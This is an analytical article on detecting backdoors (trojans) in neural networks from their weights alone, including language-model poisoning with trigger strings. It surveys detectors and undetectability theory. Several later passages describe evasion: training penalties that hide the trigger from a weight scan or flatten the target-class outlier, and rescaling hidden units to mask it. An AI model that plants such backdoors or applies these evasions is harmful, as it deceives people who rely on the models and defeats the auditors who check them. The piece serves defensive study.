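# Whether backdoored and clean neural networks with equal task performance differ detectably in their weights

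## What would count as a detectable difference in the weights?

A backdoor in a neural network is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd word in a sentence. On other inputs, the network behaves like a clean network, meaning one trained for the same task without a backdoor. A backdoor is also called a "trojan" in much of the security literature. Backdoors are a risk because people routinely use networks that strangers trained. They seldom see the training data, but they can often download the trained network itself, a long list of numbers called weights. Weight-only detection means judging from those numbers, without running the network on any input, whether it has a backdoor. The hard case is a backdoored network that does its ordinary job as well as a clean one.

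### Weights, training and triggers

A network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds another list of numbers b, and applies a simple non-linear function φ to each entry. The output of layer i is a_i = φ(W_i a_(i−1) + b_i). The entries of every W and b are the network's weights, or parameters. A small classifier of handwritten digits may have about 280,000 weights, and a large language model may have billions. Listed in a fixed order, the weights form a vector, so a network is a point in a space with one dimension per weight.

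Training from random initialisation starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's error on examples with known answers. Two runs on the same data from different random starts end with quite different weights. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network, called the reference model, on new data, and usually changes the weights only a little. The weight change is the fine-tuned network's weights minus the reference model's.

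The usual way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this to a detector of American road signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note and labelled these pictures as speed-limit signs. The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary pictures, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the clean network. When the researchers stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

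In language models, the trigger is usually a piece of text. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, describe rare strings such as "cf" as the simplest kind. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which a trigger string came just before random gibberish. A hundred such documents were too few to create the backdoor. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

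Two measures describe a network of this kind. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. The road-sign network had a clean accuracy of 89.3% and an attack success rate of 90.3%. Both measures must be adapted for text. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. They defined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that did not switch, and attack success rate as the share of triggered outputs that did.

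Two networks have equal task performance when their clean accuracy is the same, so testing them on held-out examples fails, almost by definition, to tell them apart. The test set is also unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger by chance. If a fraction p of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, a test on k inputs misses it with probability (1 − p)^k. For a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs, a test on 100,000 has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it, and even then a single wrong answer would look like any other mistake. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier. Spot checks on typical customers can confirm the classifier's accuracy but miss a backdoor triggered by changing the last digits of the requested loan amount.

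The comparison also needs equal accuracy because a detector that flags badly trained networks would look like a backdoor detector if the backdoored ones were worse at the task. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) name overall accuracy as a significant confounder in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the American TrojAI research programme. Researchers can match accuracy closely. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained 400 networks to recognise pictures of clothing in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. Average clean accuracy was 0.90 for one architecture and 0.93 for the other, with or without a backdoor, and the attack success rate was 1.0.

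Two networks can have the same overall accuracy and still behave differently. The road-sign network with the yellow-square backdoor had an average accuracy within one percentage point of the clean network's, but it was more than five points worse on speed-limit signs and about two points better on warning signs. One pair of networks isn't enough to tell whether the backdoor or random variation between training runs caused these differences.

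### Four meanings of "differ"

The claim that backdoored and clean networks differ in their weights can mean at least four things, and people often use an argument for one as if it supported another.

A detectable difference may mean only that the two weight vectors are not identical. An examiner learns almost nothing from this, because it is nearly always true, including for two clean networks trained from different random starts. Two networks with different weights can also compute the same function. Reordering the hidden units of a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of 512 units, the size of the one in the *BadNets* digit classifier, has more than 10^1166 orderings.

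A stronger claim is that honest training and backdoored training produce different probability distributions over weights. Because training involves chance, each procedure can produce many possible weight vectors, some likelier than others. Whether the distributions differ depends on which honest procedure serves as the comparison, and Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define a backdoor as undetectable with respect to a particular training algorithm. The same backdoored network may be easier or harder to pick out when compared with a different honest procedure.

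Two distributions can differ even if nobody can tell them apart in practice, and cryptography depends on this. A generator that stretches a 128-bit key into a million bits can produce only a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings, so its output is very far from uniformly distributed. Yet if the generator is good, nobody knows a practical test that separates its output from coin flips. Claiming that an efficient test can tell backdoored from clean weights therefore goes further than claiming that their distributions differ. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than chance, under a stated assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. It is statistically undetectable if no test does noticeably better than chance, however much computation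 it uses. Both kinds of undetectability have been proved for particular types of network.

Finally, "detectable" may mean that an existing detector can tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Experiments can test this. If a practical detector distinguishes two populations of networks better than chance, their distributions differ and an efficient test for them exists. A failure shows much less, since someone may later develop a better test.

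### Detection as a guessing game

A simple game makes these claims exact. Someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to run the clean or the backdooring procedure. The examiner inspects the weights of the resulting network and answers "clean" or "backdoored". Guessing without inspecting the weights would be right half the time.

Whatever the examiner's method, it amounts to choosing a set A of weight vectors that will get the answer "backdoored". Write P_b(A) for the probability that a backdoored network falls in A, and P_c(A) for the probability that a clean one does. The chance of a right answer is

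½ P_b(A) + ½ (1 − P_c(A)) = ½ + ½ (P_b(A) − P_c(A)).

The best examiner picks the A that maximizes the difference in brackets. This maximum is d, the total variation distance between the two distributions, so the highest accuracy any examiner can reach is (1 + d)/2. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) write d in an equivalent form, as half the integral of |p_b(w) − p_c(w)| over all weight vectors w, where p_b and p_c are the two probability densities. The best A is the set of weight vectors where p_b is larger than p_c.

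Suppose the only informative thing about a network is whether one particular weight is positive. It is positive in 60% of backdoored networks and 50% of clean ones, so the distance d is 0.1. The examiner does best by answering "backdoored" when the weight is positive and "clean" otherwise, which is right with probability ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.55. No detector, including any not yet invented, can exceed 55% at that distance when examining one network at a time. An examiner who receives ten independent networks from the same trainer, all clean or all backdoored, may do better, because the distance between clean and backdoored batches can be up to ten times as large.

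A small distance also limits how much accuracy a backdoor can cost. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that if honest training gives 99% accuracy, backdoored training at distance ε gives at least 99% − ε. But equal accuracy does not imply a small distance. Accuracy is one number computed from millions of weights, so two populations of networks can have the same accuracy and differ greatly in every other respect.

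If the test must be efficient, the examiner may use only sets A that a fast algorithm can recognise. Goldwasser and colleagues call the resulting difference in probabilities the distinguishing advantage. In their strongest form of undetectability, white-box undetectability, the algorithm receives the complete description of the network, including its weights, and the algorithm's advantage must shrink faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows.

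Experimenters tend to report AUC, the area under the ROC curve, and rarely report accuracy in this game. AUC applies to detectors that output a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC requires no threshold and, unlike accuracy, does not depend on how common backdoors are. If one network in a hundred has a backdoor, a detector that always answers "clean" is 99% accurate.

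The distance d also limits AUC, which is the area under the curve that plots the share of backdoored networks a detector flags against the share of clean networks it flags, as the threshold varies. The first share can't exceed the second by more than d at any threshold, so the area is at most 1 − (1 − d)²/2, or 0.595 for d = 0.1.

### What the examiner holds

The cap assumes an examiner who knows both distributions perfectly. Real examiners know much less, and how much they know depends on what they have besides the network.

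Someone who has only the network can look for abnormal weights by comparing parts of the network with each other. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) compared the final-layer weights for each class and found that those for the attacker's target class were often outliers. This method needs no data and very little computation, but it assumes that the attack has a single target class. In one of the digit experiments in *BadNets*, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up, so no single target class would stand out.

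An examiner who also has the reference model can subtract its weights from the suspect network's, which cancels everything the two share, and ask whether honest fine-tuning would have produced the remaining change. Reese and colleagues judge that having a single common source model made detection significantly easier, and that random starts made it particularly hard for weight-based methods. But the reference model has to be clean. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained only its last layers to recognise Swedish ones. The new network's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 61.6% when the trigger was present. The units that responded to the trigger were in layers that the retraining had left alone, so the weight change in those layers is exactly zero.

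The third kind of examiner has many labelled networks, some clean and some backdoored, and can train a classifier on them. Huster and colleagues did this with each weight as one input, and TrojAI supplied thousands of networks for such work. A variant needs only clean examples. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) fits a statistical model to the weights of many clean networks and flags any network to which the model assigns a low probability. Both methods test whether a network resembles those in the collection. The classifier may therefore miss a kind of backdoor that its labelled examples lack, and the anomaly detector may flag a clean network with an unusual training history.

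A reference model gives the examiner more information about the network being examined, which can raise the attainable accuracy and never lowers it. Labelled networks don't change the distance d or its cap on accuracy, but they help the examiner find a good set A, which matters a great deal in a space of millions of dimensions.

### PCA and SVD

A network has too many weights to inspect one by one, so most methods first summarise them with a few directions. Two techniques for this recur throughout the literature.

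Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of data points varies most, meaning the unit vector v for which the values v·x vary most over the data points x. Each later direction is the one with the most variation among those at right angles to all the earlier directions. Users usually keep the first few directions and discard the rest. For example, if points in two dimensions form a long, thin cloud along a diagonal, the first direction runs along the diagonal and the second runs across it. Keeping only the first replaces each point with the nearest point on the diagonal, which preserves its position along the cloud but discards its position across it.

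Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix M as a sum of simple parts, M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in order of decreasing size σ. Each part acts only on the input's component along one direction v and sends it to one output direction u. For example, a two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius one into an ellipse. The ellipse's longer half-axis has length σ₁ and points along u₁, and v₁ is the point on the circle that M sends to the end of that half-axis. The directions u and v in the first few parts are the matrix's leading directions.

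PCA across many networks and SVD of one network's weight change are easy to confuse because PCA is itself an SVD of the data table after subtracting the average. PCA across many networks treats each network as one point and finds the directions along which the networks vary. Four hundred networks yield at most 399 such directions, however many weights each network has. SVD of one network's weight change compares that network only with the reference model. It is applied to the change in a single layer's weight matrix, and its leading directions describe the inputs to which that layer's response changed most. A backdoor's weight change can dominate the SVD but barely appear in the PCA if differences in training data or random seed make the networks vary far more than the backdoor does.

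## Must a backdoor leave a mark in the weights?

People who expect weight-only detection to work often rely on a short argument. The backdoor is part of what the network does, the weights determine what the network does, so the backdoor must be in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, puts it in one line: "a trigger has to be written somewhere". Written out for a backdoored and a clean network, it has four steps:

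1. Both networks have the same architecture and run on the same code, so their outputs depend only on their weights and the input.
2. On at least one input that contains the trigger, the two networks give different outputs.
3. Both receive the same input, so the different outputs must come from different weights.
4. Therefore the two networks have different weights.

A backdoored network must have different weights from a clean one, because two networks with the same weights would give the same output on every input, including inputs with the trigger. (For a language model that picks its words at random, "output" here means the probabilities of the possible responses.) The one exception is a backdoor in the architecture instead of the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a backdoor can survive complete retraining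 from scratch.

But the argument shows only that the weights are not identical. The same four steps apply to two clean networks that disagree about a single blurry photograph. The argument doesn't establish how large the difference is, where in the network it lies, or whether another backdoored network will have a similar one. It also compares the suspect network with a clean counterpart, which the examiner usually doesn't have.

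### The missing premise

Detection also requires a property that backdoored networks share, that clean networks lack, and that an examiner can compute from the weights without knowing the trigger. It's easy to find properties that meet only some of these conditions. For example, the *BadNets* road-sign network classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign, and a clean network doesn't, but an examiner has to know about the yellow square to check for this.

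Reese and colleagues write that one common form of weight analysis "operates under the assumption" that clean and backdoored weights show distinguishable patterns. This assumption has to be tested, and a reasonable guess about the pattern can be wrong. Huster and colleagues tested whether backdoored networks have larger weights, as one might expect because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. They used image classifiers from the TrojAI programme and measured the size of each weight matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average sizes for clean and backdoored networks overlapped so heavily that classifying networks by them gave an accuracy of 0.5. A more flexible classifier, given the size of each matrix separately, reached 0.64 on networks it had not seen. The sizes therefore contained some information about the backdoor, but the researchers had no good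 explanation of why.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an examiner can learn certain backdoor triggers from labelled examples, but this does not seem to establish that a backdoor must leave a mark in the weights. The theorem covers attackers who can influence the network only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, an examiner with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get a working copy of the attacker's rule. Khilar describes the finding that triggers are legible in weights as an empirical instance of this claim, which seems to overstate the theorem's scope. The examiner in the proof starts with inputs already labelled as triggered or not, and reconstructs the rule without looking at the suspect network's weights.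 Kaneko also says explicitly that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

No theorem could prove the premise for every conceivable backdoor. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) considered a detector that has far more information than the weights: the entire training set and the exact distribution of clean examples. An examiner who has only the weights can't do better, because the weights result from training on that set. They proved that if there are infinitely many possible training examples, then for every such detector there is some combination of data and attack on which it does no better than chance. With finitely many, a universal detector is possible in principle but may need an impractical amount of data. For black-and-white pictures of handwritten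 digits, keeping the error below 10% against every attack would take at least 10^116 training examples, even if poisoned examples hardly ever coincided with clean ones. Detectors could still work against particular kinds of attack, but they would have to assume something about the attacker or the data, and the argument from representation contains no such assumption.

### One function, many weight vectors

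A network small enough to write out in full shows why the mark is hard to pin down. Suppose a classifier receives three numbers between 0 and 1 for each picture of a road sign. The first, x₁, measures how much the sign looks like a stop sign, x₂ how much it looks like a speed-limit sign, and x₃ is the brightness of one corner pixel. In ordinary pictures x₃ is never above 0.5, and the attacker's trigger sets it to 1. The network computes

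score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 2 ReLU(2x₃ − 1)

and answers "stop sign" if the score is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. ReLU is a common choice for the non-linear function φ. It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

The first two hidden units together give x₁ − x₂, which is a sensible way to do the task. The third unit is the backdoor. It outputs 0 on ordinary pictures, where 2x₃ − 1 is zero or negative, and 1 on triggered pictures, which lowers the score by 2. Since x₁ − x₂ is never more than 1, every triggered picture gets a negative score, and the network classifies it as a speed-limit sign.

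Changing the −2 to 0 gives a clean network that differs from the backdoored one in only one weight. The two networks have the same score, and so the same answer, on every ordinary picture. Ordinary pictures don't constrain this weight, since −2, 0 and 500 would all give the same clean accuracy. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses the term "data-dependent symmetry" for a transformation of the weights that preserves the outputs on some set of data, but perhaps not elsewhere.

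The −2 is not a reliable mark either. A clean network could have the same output weight and a third unit that computes ReLU(2x₃ − 3), which is zero for every possible picture.

Other changes to the weights preserve the output on every input, with or without the trigger. Reordering the hidden units is one. ReLU also allows rescaling, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes this as replacing a unit's input weights w, its bias b and its output weight a with αw, αb and a/α. (The bias is the constant the unit adds before applying ReLU.) Here is the toy network before and after moving the trigger unit to the front and rescaling all three units:

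| What the unit responds to | Original network | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ larger than x₂ | Unit 1: input weights (1, −1, 0), bias 0, output weight 1 | Unit 2: input weights (5, −5, 0), bias 0, output weight 0.2 |
| x₂ larger than x₁ | Unit 2: input weights (−1, 1, 0), bias 0, output weight −1 | Unit 3: input weights (−2, 2, 0), bias 0, output weight −0.5 |
| The trigger | Unit 3: input weights (0, 0, 2), bias −1, output weight −2 | Unit 1: input weights (0, 0, 0.2), bias −0.1, output weight −20 |

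For a stop sign with x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.3, both versions give a score of 0.7. With the trigger, both give −1.3. But someone looking for the unit with the largest input weight would pick the trigger unit in the original network and a harmless one in the rewritten network.

Larger networks have much more of this freedom. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that there are at least n₁! × n₂! × … ways to reorder the units in hidden layers of n₁, n₂, … units. Rescaling adds a continuous range of choices for every ReLU unit. Language models have further symmetries. Their attention layers compare positions in a text by multiplying "query" vectors with "key" vectors. Zhao and colleagues show that a change to the key weights can cancel the effect of transforming the query weights by any invertible matrix.

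Reordering and rescaling units don't by themselves make a backdoor undetectable. In both versions of the toy network, the trigger unit's input weight times its output weight is −4, and the unit starts to respond when x₃ passes 0.5. Zhao and colleagues review a proof that, apart from degenerate cases, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. A test can therefore use quantities that don't change under either. But a test that looks for a particular value at a particular position fails because of these symmetries. Huster and colleagues point out that training from a random start is equally likely to produce any order of the units. If one unit in a layer of 512 carries the backdoor, the average weight at any fixed position therefore shifts by only 1/512 of the change in that unit.

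Even an examiner who accounts for the reordering and rescaling cannot tell from the weights alone whether the third unit is a backdoor. That depends on which pictures are ordinary and what their correct labels are, and the weights contain neither. If the honest training pictures of speed-limit signs came from a camera that left a bright pixel in the corner, honest training could produce exactly the same unit as a legitimate if fragile way of recognising those signs. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about training data: without assumptions about how the data are structured, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features.

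### Known and unknown directions

To be detectable, a backdoor's mark has to stand out against the variation between clean networks trained from different seeds. How clearly it stands out depends greatly on whether the examiner knows where in the weights to look.

Suppose a network has a million weights, each varying independently between seeds and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. A backdoor adds a fixed vector of length 0.5 to these weights. If the change is spread evenly, each weight moves by 0.0005, a twentieth of the standard deviation, so no single weight looks unusual.

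If the examiner knows the direction of the shift, a unit vector u, they can test for it by computing the projection u·w, which is the sum of each weight times the matching entry of u. The projection averages 0 for clean networks, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and averages 0.5 for backdoored networks. The two averages are 50 standard deviations apart, so the examiner will essentially never make a mistake.

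An examiner who doesn't know the shift's direction could measure the length of the weight vector instead. A clean network's squared length averages 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100, so its length is about 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.01/√2, or 0.007. The shift is almost at right angles to the random weights in so many dimensions, so by Pythagoras the backdoored network's length is about √(10² + 0.5²), or 10.0125. The rise of 0.0125 is about 1.8 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.89 and at best 81% accuracy when half the networks have backdoors.

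Suppose a backdoor shifts a network's n weights, each with standard deviation σ, by a small vector of length δ. Clean and backdoored networks are then separated by δ/σ standard deviations along the direction of the shift, if that direction is known, and by about (δ/σ)²/√(2n) in the length of the weight vector. With about a million weights, halving the shift from 50σ to 25σ reduces the separation along the known direction from 50 to 25, and the separation in length from 1.8 to 0.44. With a billion weights and a shift of 50σ, the separation along the known direction is still 50, but the separation in length is only 0.06, which gives an AUC of about 0.52.

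Searching for the direction along which the weights project furthest gives the examiner no new information. Any vector projects furthest onto its own direction, and that projection is its length, so the search just returns the length again. If the backdoor's shift is equally likely to point in any direction, the length contains all the information about whether a backdoor is present, and the 81% is a limit for every possible detector.

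Real backdoors probably don't shift the weights in completely arbitrary directions, and even a long list of candidate directions makes a shift much easier to detect. If we measured pure noise along 50,000 candidate directions, the largest reading would exceed five standard deviations only about 1% of the time, so a shift of 50 standard deviations along one of them would be obvious.

Khilar uses a list of roughly this size. The language models Khilar examines were fine-tuned from a small reference model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the method multiplies the token's vector at a given early layer by the change fine-tuning made to that layer's weights, then measures the length of the result. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect a particular token, the length for that token should be unusually large.

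This barely works on its own. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean models and measured how far each token's score in the suspect model exceeded its usual score in the clean ones. On three backdoors tested both ways, the adjusted scores identified all three triggers and the raw scores identified none. In the main experiment, the adjusted method's top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, from two model families. This is good evidence of a mark, but the mark showed up only by comparison with a reference model and at least five clean fine-tunes.

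The comparison models must also resemble what the suspect model might be if it had no backdoor. When Khilar used the same scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor, two clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step) exceeded the threshold. Rescaling every weight change to the same size removed these false alarms.

In these experiments, the mark and the backdoor could exist separately. After Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the reference model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger token still ranked first. An attacker who knew the method could also penalise high scores for the trigger during training. That reduced successful identifications from two out of two to none, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and clean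 accuracy at 0.88. Some trace remained in all eight models trained this way, because the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the scanned groups of weights, but it no longer ranked first in the method's combined ranking. The argument from representation guarantees that some weights differ, but it is no evidence that a detector examines those weights.

### An examiner who tries every input

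An examiner with unlimited time could use the weights to compute the network's output for every possible input, including those that contain the trigger. The weights therefore contain the information about how the network responds to the trigger. Computing every output is impossible in practice, because even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible versions, about 10^236.

The examiner can tell from the table whether a network has a backdoor if he knows a property that all clean networks have and no backdoored network has. In the bank example, the loan classifier's backdoor is triggered by the last digits of the requested amount. If no clean classifier would ever reverse a decision because of those digits, the examiner can search the table for two applications that differ only in those digits and get different decisions. The classifier has a backdoor if and only if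 such a pair exists. The total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored weights is then 1, even if no practical computer could carry out the test.

Without such a rule, the complete table may not help. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a game in which an attacker picks an original function and a backdoored one that agree on most inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. If the attacker can also choose the trigger, the defender can't in general do better than chance, because the attacker can pick two functions that disagree on some input, either of which could have been the original. ARC makes defence possible by requiring a random choice of trigger after the original function is fixed. Someone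 comparing two networks' complete tables of outputs has a similar problem. The tables show where the networks disagree but not which one is wrong, so the examiner also needs to know something about the right answers or about what honest training produces.

Knowing the right answers is still not enough to detect a backdoor if clean networks make the same mistakes. There is evidence that they often do. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural counterparts of most planted backdoors, and in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) triggered inputs also fooled the clean model, though less reliably. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, every honestly trained model contains the kind of weakness that the backdoor exploits, so an exhaustive search will find the weakness whether or not anyone planted it.

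## Can a classifier trained on many networks tell the two kinds apart?

An examiner who doesn't know where backdoors show up in the weights can try to find out by training a classifier on networks labelled as clean or backdoored. The classifier will detect backdoors in new networks only if those backdoors change the weights in ways similar to the ones it was trained on.

Example networks help a great deal when different backdoors shift the weights in the same direction. In the earlier example, a backdoor shifted a vector of a million weights by 50 standard deviations in total. Suppose the examiner has 50 clean networks and 50 backdoored networks that all have this shift. Subtracting the average clean network from the average backdoored one gives an estimate of the shift's direction. Most of this estimate is noise. With n weights and N networks of each kind, the noise has a length of √(2n/N),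 which here is 200 standard deviations, four times the length of the shift. But projecting a new network onto this direction still separates the two kinds by 50 × 50/√(50² + 200²), or about 12 standard deviations. Comparing the lengths of the weight vectors, which requires no examples, separated them by only 1.8.

Most experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2024 and used image classifiers, small language models or simple game-playing agents. The TrojAI final report of January 2026 reviews many of them.

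### A linear classifier on the weights

Huster and colleagues asked whether a flat boundary in weight space, a hyperplane, can separate clean from backdoored networks. Their method has up to six steps:

1. If the networks share a reference model, subtract its weights.
2. Divide each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by its standard deviation.
3. Optionally, sort the values within each tensor.
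4. Try each tensor alone as the input to a classifier, and keep the 25 that best separate labelled networks held back for testing.
5. Score each remaining weight by how far its own AUC is from 0.5, and keep the top 1,000.
6. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each kept weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability that the network has a backdoor.

The fifth step keeps weights that tend to be either higher or lower in backdoored networks than in clean ones. It discards a weight that is unusually high in half of the backdoored networks and unusually low in the other half, because its AUC is 0.5. Such a weight could be informative, but a linear classifier cannot use it.

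Choosing weights this way can also produce false discoveries. With ten clean and ten backdoored networks, a weight unrelated to the backdoor has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. In a network with a million independent weights, about eleven would do so by chance. The results are therefore meaningful only if researchers measure them on networks that were not used to choose the weights.

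Subtracting the reference model matters because the next step then divides by the typical size of the weight change instead of the typical size of the weights. Subtraction can't by itself make the two groups separable, because it shifts every network by the same amount. Subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one TrojAI round with object detectors, and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a round with question-answering models.

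### Removing the order of the units

The 400 clothing classifiers described earlier are the closest experimental match to the question of equal task performance, since they were equally accurate with and without a backdoor. They all started from random weights, so their hidden units were in no consistent order. Sorting the weights by value makes the networks comparable despite this. For example, (0.1, −0.3, 2.0, 0.2) and (2.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3) both become (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 2.0). A classifier trained on the sorted weights loses all information about where each weight was, but it can compare the largest weight in one network with the largest in another, and so on down the list.

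Without sorting, the classifier did very poorly on these networks, especially the convolutional ones (image networks that apply the same small filters across the whole picture). With sorting, 20 labelled networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on both architectures. By the bound given earlier, an AUC of 0.95 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.68 between the two populations. These clean and backdoored networks therefore differed detectably in their weights, even though they performed their ordinary task equally well.

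The classifier also worked on a trigger that was absent from its training data. Huster and colleagues used two triggers, a checkerboard pattern and a faint watermark. They trained the classifier on clean networks and networks with one trigger, then tested it on other clean networks and networks with the other trigger.

| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
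|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

So at least part of what the classifier learned applied to both triggers. It is unclear which part, because the researchers did not identify which features of the sorted weights revealed the backdoors.

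Sorting had a similar effect on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition with backdoors designed to evade detection. These networks also started from random weights. The AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers, from 0.44 to 0.90 for German road-sign classifiers and from 0.71 to 1.0 for one set of object classifiers. For another set of object classifiers, it was 1.0 with or without sorting.

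For fine-tuned networks, sorting usually made detection worse. Their units mostly keep the roles they had in the reference model, so the position of a weight change carries information. On the ResNet image classifiers in TrojAI's eleventh round, a detector using the sizes of the weight matrices reached an accuracy of only 0.64. On ResNets from that round, sorted weight changes gave an AUC of 0.80, and weight changes in their original positions gave 1.0.

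The unsorted classifier sometimes worked on networks trained from random weights, reaching AUCs of 1.00 and 0.89 in two TrojAI rounds with game-playing agents. The paper doesn't explain this, but one possible reason is that each output unit has a fixed position and meaning, such as "stop sign" or "turn left", so its weights can be compared directly between networks.

Sorting also doesn't correct for rescaling, which changes the sorted lists but not the network's behaviour. Nothing in ordinary training encourages this kind of rescaling, but an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to use it to avoid detection.

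### The target class's weights

A detector can use the fixed outputs without any labelled networks. In a classifier's final layer, each class has its own row of weights, and the class's score is the sum of those weights times the outputs z of the previous layer. Fields and colleagues worked out what a backdoor should do to these rows.

Each training example changes row i by a small step proportional to (y_i − ŷ_i)z, where y_i is 1 if the example is labelled i and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_i is the probability the network currently gives to class i. Row i therefore accumulates positive multiples of z from examples labelled i and negative multiples from all the others. Since z is the output of a ReLU, its entries are never negative, so the positive multiples push the row's weights up.

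An attacker who wants the trigger to work on any picture adds it to pictures from every class and labels them all as the target class. A stop sign with the trigger added still looks largely like a stop sign, so its z still contains much of what the network uses to recognise stop signs. The target row therefore accumulates positive multiples of z from pictures of every class, while every other row gets them only from pictures of its own class. This should give the target row the highest average weight. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change any row's average, because it only shuffles the entries within each row.

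Fields and colleagues tested for such an outlier with Dixon's Q, a statistic from the 1950s. Q is the gap between the highest and second-highest row averages, divided by the gap between the highest and the lowest. Suppose a classifier has eight classes, with seven row averages ranging from −0.010 to 0.002 and one at 0.020. Then Q is 0.018/0.030, or 0.6. This is above 0.468, the threshold for eight classes at 90% confidence, so the highest row average counts as an outlier.

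The researchers tried the test on 502 clean and 174 backdoored TrojAI networks of many architectures. When the trigger was a coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored networks and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Backdoored networks were harder to detect when the trigger was a colour filter applied to the whole picture. According to the paper's table, a threshold that flagged 9% of clean networks missed 16.3% of these backdoored ones, although the paper's text gives 2%. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same networks they used to measure the errors, so the true error rates are probably a little higher.

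Poisoning usually adds examples to the target class, so its row might have a high average only because the class is larger. To check this, Fields and colleagues used a dataset of German road signs in which one class had 210 training pictures and another had 2,250. The target row stood out whichever of these two classes they targeted. In a larger experiment on the same data, the test separated 20 clean from 40 backdoored networks without error.

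Detection failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The attack had raised the target row's average and lowered the others, as predicted, but the target's average had been so low in the clean version that the increase didn't make it an outlier. An examiner with the clean version could have seen the change by subtracting one version's weights from the other's.

An attacker can also train the network to keep the target row's average in line with the rest. Fields and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training objective, which removed the outlier. But clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and many of the target row's weights clustered at one small negative value, a pattern no other row showed.

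The rescaling symmetry may allow an easier evasion, which they did not try. If an attacker rescales one hidden unit so that its final-layer weights become 100 times larger, that unit dominates the average of every row. The attacker can pick a unit whose weight in the target row does not stand out from its weights in the other rows. An examiner could counter this by putting every unit on a standard scale before averaging.

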